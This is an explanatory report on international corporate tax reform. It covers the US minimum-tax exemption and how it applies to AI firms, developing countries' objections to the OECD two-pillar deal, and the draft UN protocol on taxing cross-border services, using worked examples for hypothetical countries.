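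Bruegel defends the deal more cautiously. It regrets the special treatment of the United States but thinks the minimum tax could have unravelled without it. In January it counted 46 countries and territories with domestic top-up taxes, including most of those with low taxes, and by May the official list had reached 50, according to RegFollower. The increase is weak evidence of the exemption's effect, because Kenya and the other newcomers had drafted their laws earlier.

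A better reason to expect these taxes to last is the rule that L must treat all groups alike. Suppose L also hosts a French group that owes it €300m in top-up tax. If L abolished the tax to attract American companies, France would collect that €300m instead. L would therefore abolish it only if it expected to gain more than €300m from American groups. A haven that hosts few non-American companies would lose much less.

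Milin and Georges accept that the deal was better than abandoning the minimum tax or facing American retaliation. But they object that averaging lets American companies keep using tax havens, and they want Congress to adopt the country-by-country method. Kimberly Clausing, a tax economist who served in Biden's Treasury, is more critical. In *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (2026), she argues that the arrangement has weakened the agreement and increased the pressure on countries to compete over tax. She proposes an American tax of roughly 23 to 25 per cent on nearly all foreign income, which would leave the example company with little to gain from using L.

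The Inclusive Framework has promised to review the arrangement by 2029. It will look at whether profits are growing in low-tax countries without domestic top-up taxes and whether companies are moving their headquarters to benefit from the exemption. Members have committed to act on any substantial risk but have not agreed how.

### How much of the AI industry is exempt

Because the exemption depends on the parent company's home, it covers most of the largest AI businesses.

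| Business | Parent in the United States | Parent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | DeepSeek, Alibaba (China), Mistral (France) |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Huawei (China) |
| Manufacture of processors and memory | Intel, Micron | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei (China) |

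Nvidia sells most of the processors used to train large models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Manufacturing is the main exception, since TSMC makes most advanced AI processors and two South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. Some young developers, wherever they are based, still have too little revenue for the minimum tax to apply.

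TaxWatch estimated that the exemption would save Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix between $4.4bn and $7bn a year by 2026. It assigned them between 11 and 17 per cent of its total for all American groups, based on their share of foreign profits, so the figure has the same upward bias. It also assumed that the six pay tax abroad at the same rates as other American companies. Amazon rejected the calculation and said it expected to owe no more than a "nominal amount" under the minimum tax in 2025 and 2026. TaxWatch replied that Amazon's worldwide effective rate in 2024 was 13.5 per cent. That average does not show who is right, because the top-up depends on the rate in each country, which Amazon does not publish.

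How much the exemption saves a company depends on where it books its foreign profit. It saves little in Ireland and Singapore, where many American technology groups have large operations, because both have domestic top-up taxes. It saves the most on profit in places without such a tax, such as the Cayman Islands. A French AI developer with €3bn of profit in L would owe France €300m if L did not collect it. An American competitor with the same profit would owe the United States at most €243m, and nothing if it had enough high-taxed profit elsewhere. Founders of a new AI company with customers around the world would therefore have one more reason to put its parent in the United States.

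## What developing countries objected to and what they were offered

The United States won its exemption after rejecting the October 2021 agreement. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had refused to join from the start, while the other 136 members of the Inclusive Framework accepted it. Developing countries depend more on company taxes than rich countries do. These taxes bring in about 15 per cent of tax revenue in the G-24, a group of developing countries that includes Nigeria and Pakistan, and closer to 10 per cent in the OECD, according to *Developing Countries Role in International Tax Cooperation* (2024).

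### Why four countries stayed out

Kenya began collecting a 1.5 per cent digital services tax in January 2021, and the agreement would have made it stop. By October, 89 companies were paying the tax. Only 11 of the roughly 100 groups that Amount A would cover operated in Kenya, according to Terra Saidimu, a commissioner at the Kenya Revenue Authority. Saidimu told a conference that the "numbers need some interrogation", as Mersie reported in *Kenya spurns global tax deal saying numbers need interrogation*.

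Kenya would therefore lose the tax from 78 companies as soon as it joined, according to the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators' *Kenya and the Inclusive Framework* (2021). In exchange, Amount A also covers makers of medicines and consumer goods, which owed no digital tax, and it requires €1m of local sales but no local operations. For a company with a 30 per cent margin, like the example company, Kenya would have collected 1.5 per cent of local sales under either tax. Under Amount A, that comes from applying Kenya's 30 per cent tax rate to a quarter of the profit above a 10 per cent margin. But the digital tax also applied to companies that were too small or not profitable enough for Amount A.

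Kenya asked negotiators to lower the revenue threshold from €20bn to €750m. The OECD's 2020 plan had used €750m, as Starkov and Jin (2024) note in *A Toss Up?*, but that plan covered only digital and consumer-facing businesses.

In *Statement by Mrs. (Dr.) Zainab Shamsuna Ahmed* (Ahmed, 2021), Nigeria's finance minister explained in December 2021 why her government had refused the deal. She said most of the well-known companies that earned money in Nigeria from abroad were already subject to its digital presence rule but were too small for Amount A. Nigeria would also have to withdraw its own measures for every company, including those outside Amount A, and she expected it to lose more than it gained. She objected to binding arbitration because the Nigerian constitution gives tax disputes to the Federal High Court, and because arbitration was expensive and past awards had been unreasonable.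 She added that an opt-out for developing countries would soon lapse.

Nigerian officials gave different figures for the number of companies at stake. Ahmed said that fewer than half of the 100 or so groups were of interest to Nigeria. Matthew Gbonjubola, who led Nigeria's negotiators, had said at the conference where Saidimu spoke that the agreement would cover only six.

Pakistan decided to wait for the treaty texts. An official paper quoted in The News' *Biggest corporate sector tax deal by OECD* called the 25 per cent share of residual profit too small and the loss of Pakistan's own taxes a setback. It also argued that a country of 230 million people would bargain better by keeping its options open. The finance minister later said the deal offered nothing to developing countries (Pinner, 2021, *OECD Tax Deal Leaves Out Developing Nations, Pakistan Says*).

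Sri Lanka objected to the minimum tax. It had promised a 40-year tax holiday to multinationals that invested in Colombo Port City, a development on the capital's seafront. The Treasury secretary, Sajith Attygalle, said the deal "inhibits our ability to grant any tax concession" (Fernando, 2021, *Government defends decision to ignore global minimum tax rate for MNCs*). The finance ministry later asked the OECD for more time to decide, according to the Sunday Times' *OECD's global tax pact*.

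Sri Lanka could not protect its tax holiday by staying out of the deal. If a British group earned €20m in the port city and paid no tax there, the UK could collect up to €3m from the parent company under the income inclusion rule, whether or not Sri Lanka had joined. Sri Lanka could have kept the €3m by charging its own top-up tax, but that would have broken its promise to investors.

### What the deal was worth

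The OECD replied that the four countries would gain. Ben Dickson, one of its tax officials, said that tens of millions of dollars were at stake for Kenya and other African countries. In The News' *If it joins 136 countries' tax deal*, Pascal Saint-Amans, then head of the OECD's tax centre, estimated that Pakistan could gain up to $150m a year. He expected Pillar One to add 1 to 1.5 per cent to developing countries' corporate tax revenue on average, and Pillar Two to add another 1.5 to 2 per cent.

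Gbonjubola rejected the OECD's method, saying that its economists had used the size of Nigeria's economy to guess how much Nigerians would buy, and that the result was far from his own team's figures. He also expected rich countries to receive 70 to 80 per cent of any gains, according to TheCable's *FIRS*. Outsiders could not easily check either side's figures, because the OECD's 2023 study of Amount A gave results only for broad groups of countries.

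Starkov and Jin, economists at the consulting firm NERA, estimated each country's share of Amount A. The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), which represents African tax authorities, was among the organisations that commissioned the study. Starkov and Jin identified 100 multinational groups that Amount A would have covered in 2022 and based their estimates on a commercial database of company sales. They compared the result with a 3 per cent digital services tax on profitable companies with revenue above €750m.

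For 38 ATAF members together, Amount A would have raised about €684m. The digital tax would have raised €559m if it covered only companies whose main business was automated digital services, and €1.2bn if it also covered companies for which those services were only part of the business. These results are mixed even though critics of Amount A paid for the study, which makes them more believable.

The study also gives estimates based on each country's share of world consumer spending, shown here for the four refusers and the Philippines.

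| Country | Amount A | 3% tax, mainly digital companies | 3% tax, wider group of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | €70m | €70m | €112m |
| Nigeria | €256m | €265m | €423m |
| Pakistan | €236m | €252m | €402m |
| Sri Lanka | €29m | €36m | €57m |
| Philippines | €207m | €257m | €410m |

Starkov and Jin warn that this method probably overstates the sums, because multinationals sell disproportionately in rich countries. The method has the weakness that Gbonjubola complained about. Even the commercial database fills its gaps partly by assuming that sales follow national output.

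The amounts are all overstated, so the comparison between columns is more useful than the amounts themselves. At Kenya's 2021 rate of 1.5 per cent, the digital tax would have raised between €35m and €56m, less than Amount A. Kenya's actual tax had no size threshold, so smaller companies would have added to that. Nigeria's digital presence rule can take 6 per cent of turnover, which would raise between €530m and €850m if every company paid, two to three times as much as Amount A. On these figures, Nigeria had a strong financial reason to refuse, while Kenya's financial reason depended on how much small companies paid and how quickly Kenya could raise its rate.

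### What African governments asked for

In May 2021, before the agreement, ATAF proposed its own version of Amount A, with a revenue threshold that could fall to €250m, according to the business-services firm Diacron (2021). It also wanted countries to share a portion of a company's total profit instead of its residual profit. When negotiators kept residual profit and set the share at between 20 and 30 per cent, ATAF asked for at least 35 per cent, RegFollower reported.

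ATAF argued that sharing only residual profit was unfair to countries where a digital company had no office. A country with a local subsidiary could tax the subsidiary's ordinary profit and might also get part of the residual profit, while a country served from abroad would get only part of the residual profit. The table applies ATAF's proposals to Country H.

| ATAF's proposal | What governments agreed in October 2021 | Tax for H under the proposal | Tax for H under the agreement |
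|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of total profit (ATAF gave no fixed share) | A quarter of residual profit | €7.5m | €5m |
| 35% of residual profit | 25% of residual profit | €7m | €5m |
| Revenue threshold of €250m | €20bn | €3.75m more, from a second AI company | €0 from that company |
| Optional binding arbitration for countries with few disputes | Mandatory, with an option for some developing countries | No change | No change |

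The second AI company has revenue of €15bn and a 50 per cent margin, and makes 1 per cent of its sales in H. Even if ATAF had won both the lower threshold and the 35 per cent share, H would have collected €12.25m from the two companies, about two-thirds of the €18m it has lost in wage tax.

In July 2021 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of 55 developing countries, called the deal historic but "limited and disappointing". In October, the South Centre (2021) said the final agreement broke new ground by treating a multinational as a single business instead of a collection of separate companies, but it continued to criticise the details. Its *Global Minimum Tax Rate Detached from Developing Country Realities* (2022) argued that a 15 per cent minimum tax rate did not suit most developing countries.

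It also promoted Article 12B, a clause in the UN's model treaty that lets a country tax payments for automated digital services. The South Centre's *Two Pillar Solution* presented the clause as likely to raise far more than Amount A. But *A Tough Call?* (Starkov and Jin, 2022), a study the South Centre helped to commission, found that a narrow version with a 3 per cent rate might not raise enough to make it preferable to Amount A, although a wider version with a higher rate could.

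### The subject-to-tax rule

The agreement included two measures meant mainly for poorer countries. One, the subject-to-tax rule, deals with payments from a company in a developing country to another company in its group. These payments reduce the profit that the developing country can tax, and a tax treaty may prevent it from taxing the payments themselves. If the recipient's country taxes the income at less than 9 per cent, the rule lets the developing country charge the difference.

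The rule covers interest, royalties, payments for distribution rights, insurance premiums, fees for guarantees and other finance, equipment rental and all services within the group. It excludes capital gains. *Analysing the Impact of UN and OECD Subject to Tax Rule* (Tandon and Rao, 2025) lists two further limits. The payments must exceed €1m a year, or €250,000 in an economy smaller than €40bn. For anything except interest and royalties, the price must also be more than 8.5 per cent above the recipient's costs. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country spends €10m on a service and charges its sister company €10.8m, the rule does not apply because the markup is only 8 per cent.

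H would collect nothing from the example company, because its customers there are independent firms and households. Payments to the American parent would not qualify anyway, because the United States taxes profit at 21 per cent, above the 9 per cent limit.

The result would be different if the group sold through a subsidiary in H. Suppose the subsidiary collected the €400m from customers and paid €380m to the group's company in Country L, which taxes profit at 5 per cent, and a treaty stopped H from taxing that payment. The rule would let H charge 4 per cent, or €15.2m, three times what Amount A would give it. L would count that charge as tax paid when calculating its top-up under the 15 per cent minimum tax, so L's €300m would fall by €15.2m and the company would pay no more overall. If L had no top-up tax, the company would bear the cost, but could avoid it by closing the subsidiary and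 selling to H from abroad.

Low-tax countries can also avoid the rule by setting their ordinary rate at 9 per cent, the rate in Hungary and the United Arab Emirates. The test uses the legal rate, adjusted for some special regimes, not the share of profit the recipient pays in tax.

The 9 per cent limit does little for countries whose treaties already let them tax such payments at a higher rate. The South Centre's *Enforcing Secondary Taxing Rights* (2023) compared this limit with the average rates on interest and royalties in the treaties of 100 developing countries and found that only 25 would benefit. Pakistan already charged 10 to 20 per cent on such payments. Its officials also wanted the rule to cover capital gains, shipping and air transport.

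Governments can add the rule to many treaties at once through a multilateral agreement, which opened for signature in October 2023. Nine countries signed at a ceremony in September 2024. Three were African (Benin, Cabo Verde and the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and the others were Indonesia, Turkey, Romania, San Marino, Barbados and Belize. Ten more countries said they intended to sign. The four countries that refused the deal were not among the nine or the ten. The agreement amends a treaty only after both countries in that treaty have signed and ratified it.

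Members with rates below 9 per cent have promised to accept the rule when a developing member asks for it, according to the OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023). A developing country therefore has to identify the treaties that cost it money and make the requests itself.

The UN's tax committee has approved a broader version of the OECD's rule. It also covers payments between unrelated companies, has no minimum size, and would let each pair of countries choose its own rate. Under this version, H could tax its customers' payments to the company in L if L agreed to put the clause in their treaty. Tandon and Rao expect it to raise more than the OECD's rule, which they estimate would bring modest gains, but they say reliable figures for each country would require company-level data.

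### Amount B

Amount B simplifies the pricing of routine sales work. When a multinational's local distributor reports a suspiciously low profit on goods it buys from its parent, the tax office normally has to compare it with similar independent distributors, and many poor countries have few of them. ATAF's members have told it that disputes over such profits take up much of their limited capacity for checking transfer prices, according to RegFollower.

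The method replaces that search with a table of standard profit margins, from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of sales. The margin depends on the industry and on how much the distributor spends on assets and running costs. If a distributor in H sells €50m of computer servers a year and its standard margin is 3 per cent, it reports a profit of €1.5m and pays H €375,000 in tax. If the group had claimed a 1 per cent margin, H would have received €125,000.

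The example company has no distributor in H, so Amount B raises nothing from it. Opening one would not help much, because the final 2024 guidance covers only physical goods, although negotiators had considered including digital goods in 2023. The method therefore excludes a reseller of AI subscriptions but could cover a reseller of the chips that AI runs on.

Countries have been able to adopt the method for financial years starting from January 2025. The US tax authority announced in December 2024 that companies could choose to use it. Members of the Inclusive Framework have promised to respect the result when a low- or middle-income country on an agreed list applies it, provided the two countries have a tax treaty. The United States wants to make the method mandatory and has linked that demand to Amount A, according to Tandon and Rao. A mandatory method would suit American groups by limiting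 the profit that foreign tax offices could assign to their distributors.

### Equal members with unequal influence

All members of the Inclusive Framework are formally equal, and the OECD describes their decisions as consensus. But the October 2021 agreement went ahead without four of them, and Ahmed said it was not a consensus. According to RegFollower, Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network complained that there were no published voting rules for the January 2026 package and no record of who had supported or opposed it.

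Some governments that joined had the same doubts as those that refused. H.M.W.C. Bandara, the head of Sri Lanka's tax authority, told the Sunday Times that many countries shared Sri Lanka's worry about losing foreign investment but "kept silent". Joining had few consequences for them at that stage, because the text of Amount A did not yet exist.

By then the G7 had settled the outline. Its finance ministers met in London in June 2021 and backed a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent and the right of market countries to tax at least 20 per cent of the profit above a 10 per cent margin. Less than four weeks later, the Inclusive Framework adopted the same structure, with a range of 20 to 30 per cent for the market countries' share. ATAF had submitted its alternative in May, but the agreed terms excluded both a share of total profit and 35 per cent of residual profit.

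Lack of effort does not explain the result. Ahmed said that Nigeria had "committed enormous resources" and raised its concerns at every stage, but that most of them were ignored. Gbonjubola said that the rich members had been "very indifferent". Both were disappointed negotiators, but the gap between their proposals and the final text supports their accounts.

Ireland, Estonia and Hungary also declined to sign in July 2021, but they had more success. The July text set a minimum rate of "at least 15 per cent". By October the rate was exactly 15 per cent, as Ireland had wanted, and all three had joined. Under the EU's unanimity rule, any one of them could have blocked the minimum tax across the union, whereas Kenya and Nigeria had no comparable veto.

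Developing countries won some changes. A group now needs only €250,000 of sales to be taxable in a small economy, after ATAF complained that the earlier test favoured larger economies. Some developing countries can also choose whether to accept binding arbitration on matters related to Amount A. The subject-to-tax rule now covers services, whereas the 2019 plan gave priority to interest and royalties. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to developing countries' influence. Tandon and Rao trace the subject-to-tax rule to a German proposal, and the United States has its own reasons to support Amount B.

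Their objections had more effect on where negotiations take place. In *Positioning the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), the South African Institute of International Affairs attributes the push for UN talks to a system that has long favoured countries where investors are based. It adds that the OECD process has relied on political support from the G20, which the UN talks still have to win.

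### From refusal to Nigeria's own minimum tax

Kenya and Nigeria softened their positions in 2023. Kenya's president announced in March that the country would review its digital tax and align it with the two pillars, and an OECD delegation ran a workshop for Nigerian officials in April (Tax Journal, *International review for May*). Both countries approved the Inclusive Framework's progress statement that July, while Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not (EY, *OECD releases outcome statement on progress on Pillars One and Two*). Sri Lanka had still not signed the two-pillar agreement in 2026 (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026).

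Other countries' minimum taxes gave African governments a reason to act even if they disliked the deal. The African Tax Administration Forum warned in February 2026 that without new laws, other countries would collect tax that belonged to its members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Tax Redo Leaves Africa Still Vulnerable to Revenue Loss* (2026). The January package had already reduced this risk in the case of American multinationals.

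Nigeria announced in May 2022 that it rejected both pillars. It has since written its own 15 per cent minimum tax into law, and the official gazette published two sets of detailed regulations on 9 November 2026. One set covers companies in Nigeria, and the other covers foreign companies that Nigerian companies control. Both apply to tax returns due after 31 August.

Nigeria calculates top-up tax separately for each company, according to the *Pillar Two Developments Tracker*, whereas the OECD's model combines all of a group's companies in a country. Suppose a foreign group has two Nigerian subsidiaries that each earn €10m, and one pays 5 per cent tax while the other pays 25 per cent. Their average is 15 per cent, the minimum rate, so the group would owe no top-up under the OECD's model. If each company were assessed separately, the first would owe €1m, before any deductions.

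The regulations do not by themselves secure OECD recognition for Nigeria's tax. They also do not cover an AI company that sells to Nigerians from abroad without a Nigerian subsidiary. To tax that company's profit, Nigeria still has to use its digital presence rule.

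## The United Nations draft treaty on taxing cross-border services

Nigeria can use its digital presence rule only against companies that no tax treaty protects. Governments are negotiating a treaty at the United Nations that would give every participating country a similar right. Under the draft, a country could tax foreign companies that sell services to its residents, even those with no office there. The treaty would be a protocol, an agreement attached to a planned UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation. For Country H, the draft could be worth several times as much as Amount A. But the draft still leaves the maximum tax rates blank, and governments disagree about whether the protocol should override existing tax treaties.

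### How the talks began

The African Group, which represents 54 countries at the UN, proposed the resolution that started the process. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2022, 14 months after Kenya and Nigeria refused to join the two-pillar agreement. A year later the Assembly set up a committee to write terms of reference, although most rich countries voted against it. In December 2024 it approved the terms by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States, the UK, Japan and Canada were among the nine, and the EU's members abstained.

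The terms of reference called for a framework convention and two early protocols, one of them on cross-border services. The negotiating committee later chose tax disputes for the other, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). A country can join the convention without joining either protocol.

The American delegation walked out of the committee's first meeting in February 2025, and no other country followed. Tax Justice Network's *The last chance* (2026) argues that the new rules would still apply to American multinationals in the countries that sign, which is only partly true. The draft protocol covers residents of participating countries, so it would apply to an American group's Irish subsidiary if Ireland joined. But if H has a tax treaty with the United States, the protocol could not remove the protection that treaty gives an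 American parent company, because a treaty does not bind a country that has not joined it.

The committee published its first full drafts in July 2026, and delegates debated them in New York from 3 to 13 August. The Nairobi session, which began on 30 November and ends on 10 December, is the sixth of nine. A revised draft of the convention came out on 16 November, according to *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* by the Center for Economic and Social Rights. It is unclear whether the committee has also revised the services protocol since July.

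Three more sessions are due in 2027. Under the schedule in the United Nations' *Workstream II Co-Leads' Draft Issues Note* (2025), all three texts would go to the General Assembly in the second half of that year, nearly five years after the first resolution. Countries would then have to sign and ratify them, and the draft does not yet specify how many ratifications the protocol needs.

Observers disagree about how well the talks are going. *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups that supports the convention, describes the process as on track and moving quickly. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called the August session a procedural gain for African governments but not a breakthrough on substance. Fabricius's *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (2026) reports that the talks had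 not resolved the fundamental differences between governments.

### Where AI fits

The draft divides services into three categories and excludes international shipping and air transport.

| Category | What it covers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated digital services | Services over the internet or another network with minimal human involvement by the provider | A chatbot subscription, or paid access to a model |
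| Fees for services | Payments for any other service, except wages | A consultant who adapts a model for one client |
| Insurance premiums | Premiums paid to foreign insurers | None |

AI subscriptions and model access fit the draft's definition of automated digital services. Its list of examples includes search engines, online advertising and cloud computing. A May version, described in The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations' right to tax tech giants*, had a similar list. The Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) argues that the list is only illustrative, so AI services already qualify if they meet the definition. The campaign group still wants the text to mention them, so that countries interpret the rule the same way.

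The African Group made the same request in August, and Russia supported it. The group also proposed changing "minimal human involvement" to "no or minimal", so that nobody could argue that fully autonomous software falls outside the definition. The United Arab Emirates objected that the category was already exceptionally broad and had no minimum revenue or transaction size.

The lack of a revenue minimum helps Country H. An AI company with revenue of €15bn is too small for Amount A, however profitable it is. If it makes 1 per cent of its sales in H, a 5 per cent tax on those sales would raise €7.5m.

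A bank that licenses a copy of an AI model and runs it on its own servers may be paying a royalty instead of a service fee. The digital services article excludes royalties, and no other article deals with them. They would therefore fall under the general category of fees, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026). The council, an American business association, doubts that the drafters intended this.

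### Which country may tax the payment

The UN already publishes a model treaty that countries can copy when they negotiate with each other. Under the model, the country where the payer lives or is based may tax a payment for services. The draft protocol adds other tests for which country may tax, and each later test applies only if the earlier ones do not.

| Order | Automated digital services | Fees for other services |
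|---|---|---|
| First | Where the consumer is resident | Where people perform the service |
| Second | Where the end users are | Where the consumer is resident |
| Third | Where the user data come from | Where the payer is resident, or where the payer deducts the payment from taxable profit |

When a firm in H subscribes to the example company's service, the consumer is resident in H, so H may tax the payment. All €400m of sales in the example would count.

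The order of the tests works against H when software replaces outsourced work. Suppose a foreign group employs people in H to answer calls for an American bank. H can tax the group's profit from this work because the employees are physically present there. If the bank replaces them with an AI service, the service counts as automated and the place of performance no longer matters. The consumer is the bank, which is resident in the United States, so H can no longer tax the profit once the workers have lost their jobs.

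The draft does better than Amount A when an American software firm builds the example company's model into a product and sells that product in H. The software firm's payment to the example company would still count as American, but H could tax what its residents pay the software firm, whatever the firm's size, unless a treaty prevented it.

Negotiators also disagree about whether the tests allow only one country to tax a payment. Suppose a German bank pays €10m a year for an AI service that its staff use in Germany and H. If the tests apply in strict order, Germany may tax the whole payment and H gets nothing. If each country applies the tests for itself, H could claim that the end users are there, and two 5 per cent taxes would take €1m. Norway and Switzerland warned in August that the text allowed such double claims, according to *UN tax convention*, Tax Justice Network's running record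 of the talks. Spain, the UK and Japan preferred a rule that identifies one country. France asked whether an order of priority was compatible with the convention's commitment to a fair division of taxing rights.

Tax Justice Network is similarly concerned that if one country gets the whole taxing right, others that contributed to the business get nothing. It prefers to divide the profit among the contributing countries by formula. In an analysis for ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, Frederik Heitmüller suggests borrowing from Amount A's detailed rules on where sales count, or setting a minimum size for some of the links. The draft does not yet define "consumer", "end user" or "user data", so how it treats AI inside other companies' products could still change.

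### What Country H would collect

H could tax the example company in two ways. Gross taxation takes a percentage of the payment, which the customer usually withholds. Net taxation applies H's ordinary rate to a share of the company's profit. The draft lets the company choose net taxation for all three categories of service.

The draft leaves the maximum gross rates blank and does not make clear whether all members would agree on common rates or each pair of countries would set its own, so the 5 per cent rate here is only an illustration. The example also assumes that the group sells to H through a subsidiary in a participating country, because the United States has left the talks.

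Article 12B of the UN model, which covers automated digital services, has its own net option with a fixed formula. The country multiplies local revenue by the group's profit margin and can tax 30 per cent of the result. The draft instead calls for a "reasonable allocation" of the company's profit that takes account of the local share of its total revenue. If H used that share alone, it could tax 1 per cent of the €12bn.

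| Method | Calculation | Company earns €12bn | Company earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% gross tax | 5% × €400m | €20m | €20m |
| Net tax by share of sales | 25% × 1% × €12bn | €30m | €0 |
| Article 12B formula | 25% × 30% × €400m × 30% | €9m | €0 |
| Draft protocol, if the company picks the cheaper method | Lower of the first two rows | €20m | €0 |

The €20m would more than replace the €18m of wage tax that H's government has lost, and is four times what Amount A would raise. But a loss-making company would choose net taxation and owe nothing, as it would under Amount A.

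When the company picks the cheaper method, the result is:

tax collected = local sales × the lower of (gross rate) and (local tax rate × company's profit margin)

At a 5 per cent gross rate and H's 25 per cent tax rate, a company with a 20 per cent profit margin would pay the same tax under both methods. A company would prefer gross taxation if its margin were higher than that and net taxation if it were lower. Tax Justice Network therefore describes the gross tax as the maximum a company would pay, and argues that the rate should be relatively high. Raising the rate above 7.5 per cent would not increase the example company's tax, because it would switch to net taxation and pay €30m.

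India supports the option of net taxation but says the draft relies too much on each country's own law, so the option would work better in some countries than in others. Nigeria objected that local companies have no such choice. It also argued that the draft already lets a country tax foreign suppliers on profit under its own law, as long as the tax stays below the maximum.

### Ways to reduce the tax

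The net option depends on the phrase "reasonable allocation", which the draft does not define. Kenya's delegate warned that multinationals would use it to argue that their profits belong in the offshore countries where they hold their intellectual property. France called the wording unworkable.

Another weakness is that the net calculation, unlike Article 12B, does not take the whole group's profit into account. Suppose the subsidiary that sells to H has worldwide sales of €2bn and pays most of that to other companies in the group for the right to use the model, leaving it with a profit of €40m. H accounts for a fifth of the subsidiary's sales, so it could tax €8m of profit and would collect €2m. Tax officials in H would have little chance of challenging the internal payments, because payer and recipient would both be abroad.

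A group could get a similar result by counting its businesses separately. The draft refers to profit from the "relevant business activity" but doesn't explain how broad that is. If the example company made all its profit from cloud computing and none from chatbots, it could argue that its chatbot business should count separately and that it owed H nothing.

Heitmüller also points out that a company could reduce its tax bill in H by hiring a few people there. If a company operates through employees in a country, the draft lets that country tax the net profit those employees generate. A company could open a small sales office and claim that H may tax nothing else. If the office made a profit of €100,000, H would collect €25,000. Heitmüller thinks the drafters probably did not intend this and recommends a general rule against avoidance.

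The draft has one protection against the use of low-tax countries, modelled on the UN version of the subject-to-tax rule. If the supplier's country taxes the income below a certain rate, the source country does not have to follow the protocol's limits. If the example company sold to H through Country L, where the rate is 5 per cent, H could apply its own law in full. South Centre's *Input for WS II on Taxation of Services* (2026) recommends that the protocol specify the minimum rate, so that each pair of countries does not have to negotiate it. The African Group questioned the term "statutory rate", because a country can have several.

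Free services are harder to tax. If people in H use a free chatbot and the company benefits only from their data, there is no payment to withhold tax from. Taxing net profit by share of sales also raises nothing, because local revenue is zero. Tax Justice Network has asked negotiators to work out how to value these exchanges of data for services.

### Who would pay

When a company pays tax in H, the draft requires the company's home country to subtract that tax from its own bill, up to the amount it would have charged on the same income. Suppose the example company's sales to H earn €120m of profit in a participating home country with a 25 per cent tax rate. The home country would charge €30m. If H takes €20m, the home country keeps €10m and the company still pays €30m in total. H's money would therefore come from another government's budget, which helps explain why countries that export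 many services resist the draft.

A company with a 5 per cent margin would be worse off under gross taxation. It would earn €20m on sales of €400m, and a 5 per cent tax on those sales would take the whole profit. Its home country would have charged only €5m, so it could give no more than €5m in relief, and the draft does not let companies carry the remaining €15m forward to later years. If the company chose net taxation, it would owe H only €5m and could subtract all of that from its home tax bill.

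The National Foreign Trade Council's members oppose gross taxes on services, whatever the rate, because they apply to revenue even when a company makes no profit. The council also says that companies may pass the cost on to local customers and that home countries often refuse full relief for the tax. It supports net taxation in principle but says it cannot judge the draft's version until negotiators define it. Its objection to gross tax is strongest for companies with low margins and no workable net option, and weaker for an AI company with a 30 per cent margin, which pays less under the gross tax.

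The council also cites an Oxford Economics study commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce, another business group. The study examined Article 12AA of the UN model, which allows gross taxation of a wide range of services, and concluded that developing economies would lose more tax revenue through reduced trade, investment and growth than they would collect. José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia, called the analysis flawed. The study did not test the draft protocol, which has a net option for every category. It is also less relevant to online subscriptions than to consulting and engineering, where projects are often tied to foreign investment.

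Developing countries also sell services, as RegFollower notes in its account of the study. If an outsourcing firm in H worked for a Kenyan bank, Article 12AA would let Kenya tax the payment. The draft protocol instead gives priority to the place where the service is performed, which here is H. That would protect countries that depend on call centres, provided that negotiators also stop two countries from claiming tax on the same payment.

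### Digital services taxes under the protocol

Governments argue that ordinary tax treaties do not cover digital services taxes. The draft expressly covers them, along with any other tax on services with an economic effect similar to that of an income tax, but it does not cover value-added tax.

A country that joined would therefore have to keep its digital services tax within the protocol's limits when taxing companies from other participating countries. In return, those countries would have to give their companies relief for that tax. If the limit were 5 per cent, H could keep a 3 per cent tax on digital sales and collect €12m from the example company.

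France and Spain said that their national courts classify their digital taxes as indirect taxes, so treating them as income taxes could cause legal problems at home. The UK and Norway worried that the draft did not clearly separate indirect taxes from income taxes. The National Foreign Trade Council wants the protocol to cover only conventional income taxes, because the United States and many other countries do not give relief for anything else. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria supported including digital services taxes.

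Liselott Kana, who then co-led the talks on the protocol, pointed out in February that some governments that opposed gross taxation had introduced digital services taxes with the same economic effect. Austria's delegate acknowledged that the country's own tax applied to gross revenue, with no option to be taxed on a net basis instead.

Joining the protocol would not protect H from the tariffs Trump has threatened over such taxes, because the United States would have no duty to accept a treaty it had not joined.

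### The treaties already in force

The protocol's effect depends largely on whether it would override existing tax treaties between countries. Heitmüller combined 2023 trade data with treaty information to calculate how much of each group's spending on foreign services those treaties already cover.

| | Low income | Lower middle income | Upper middle income | High income | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
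| Share of the group's total services imports covered by treaties | 11% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Average share per country | 12% | 35% | 42% | 59% | 43% |

The first row gives more weight to countries that import more. The large gap between the two rows for lower-middle-income countries suggests that the biggest importers among them have many more treaties than the smaller ones. The figures include transport, which the draft excludes, and they do not show how much tax each treaty allows.

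If the protocol applied only where no treaty exists, it would affect about a fifth of the world's services imports. It would cover most of the services imports of low-income countries, but these countries have the least need for a new right to tax, because without a treaty a country can already tax foreign suppliers under its own law. Joining the protocol would limit how much tax it could charge.

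H's result depends on its treaty with the supplier's country. The table assumes that H has adopted Nigeria's method, a tax of 6 per cent of local sales, and that the protocol limits gross taxation to 5 per cent.

| | Tax before the protocol | Protocol overrides treaties | Protocol leaves treaties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H has a treaty that blocks its tax | €0 | €20m | €0 |
| H has no treaty | €24m | €20m | €20m |

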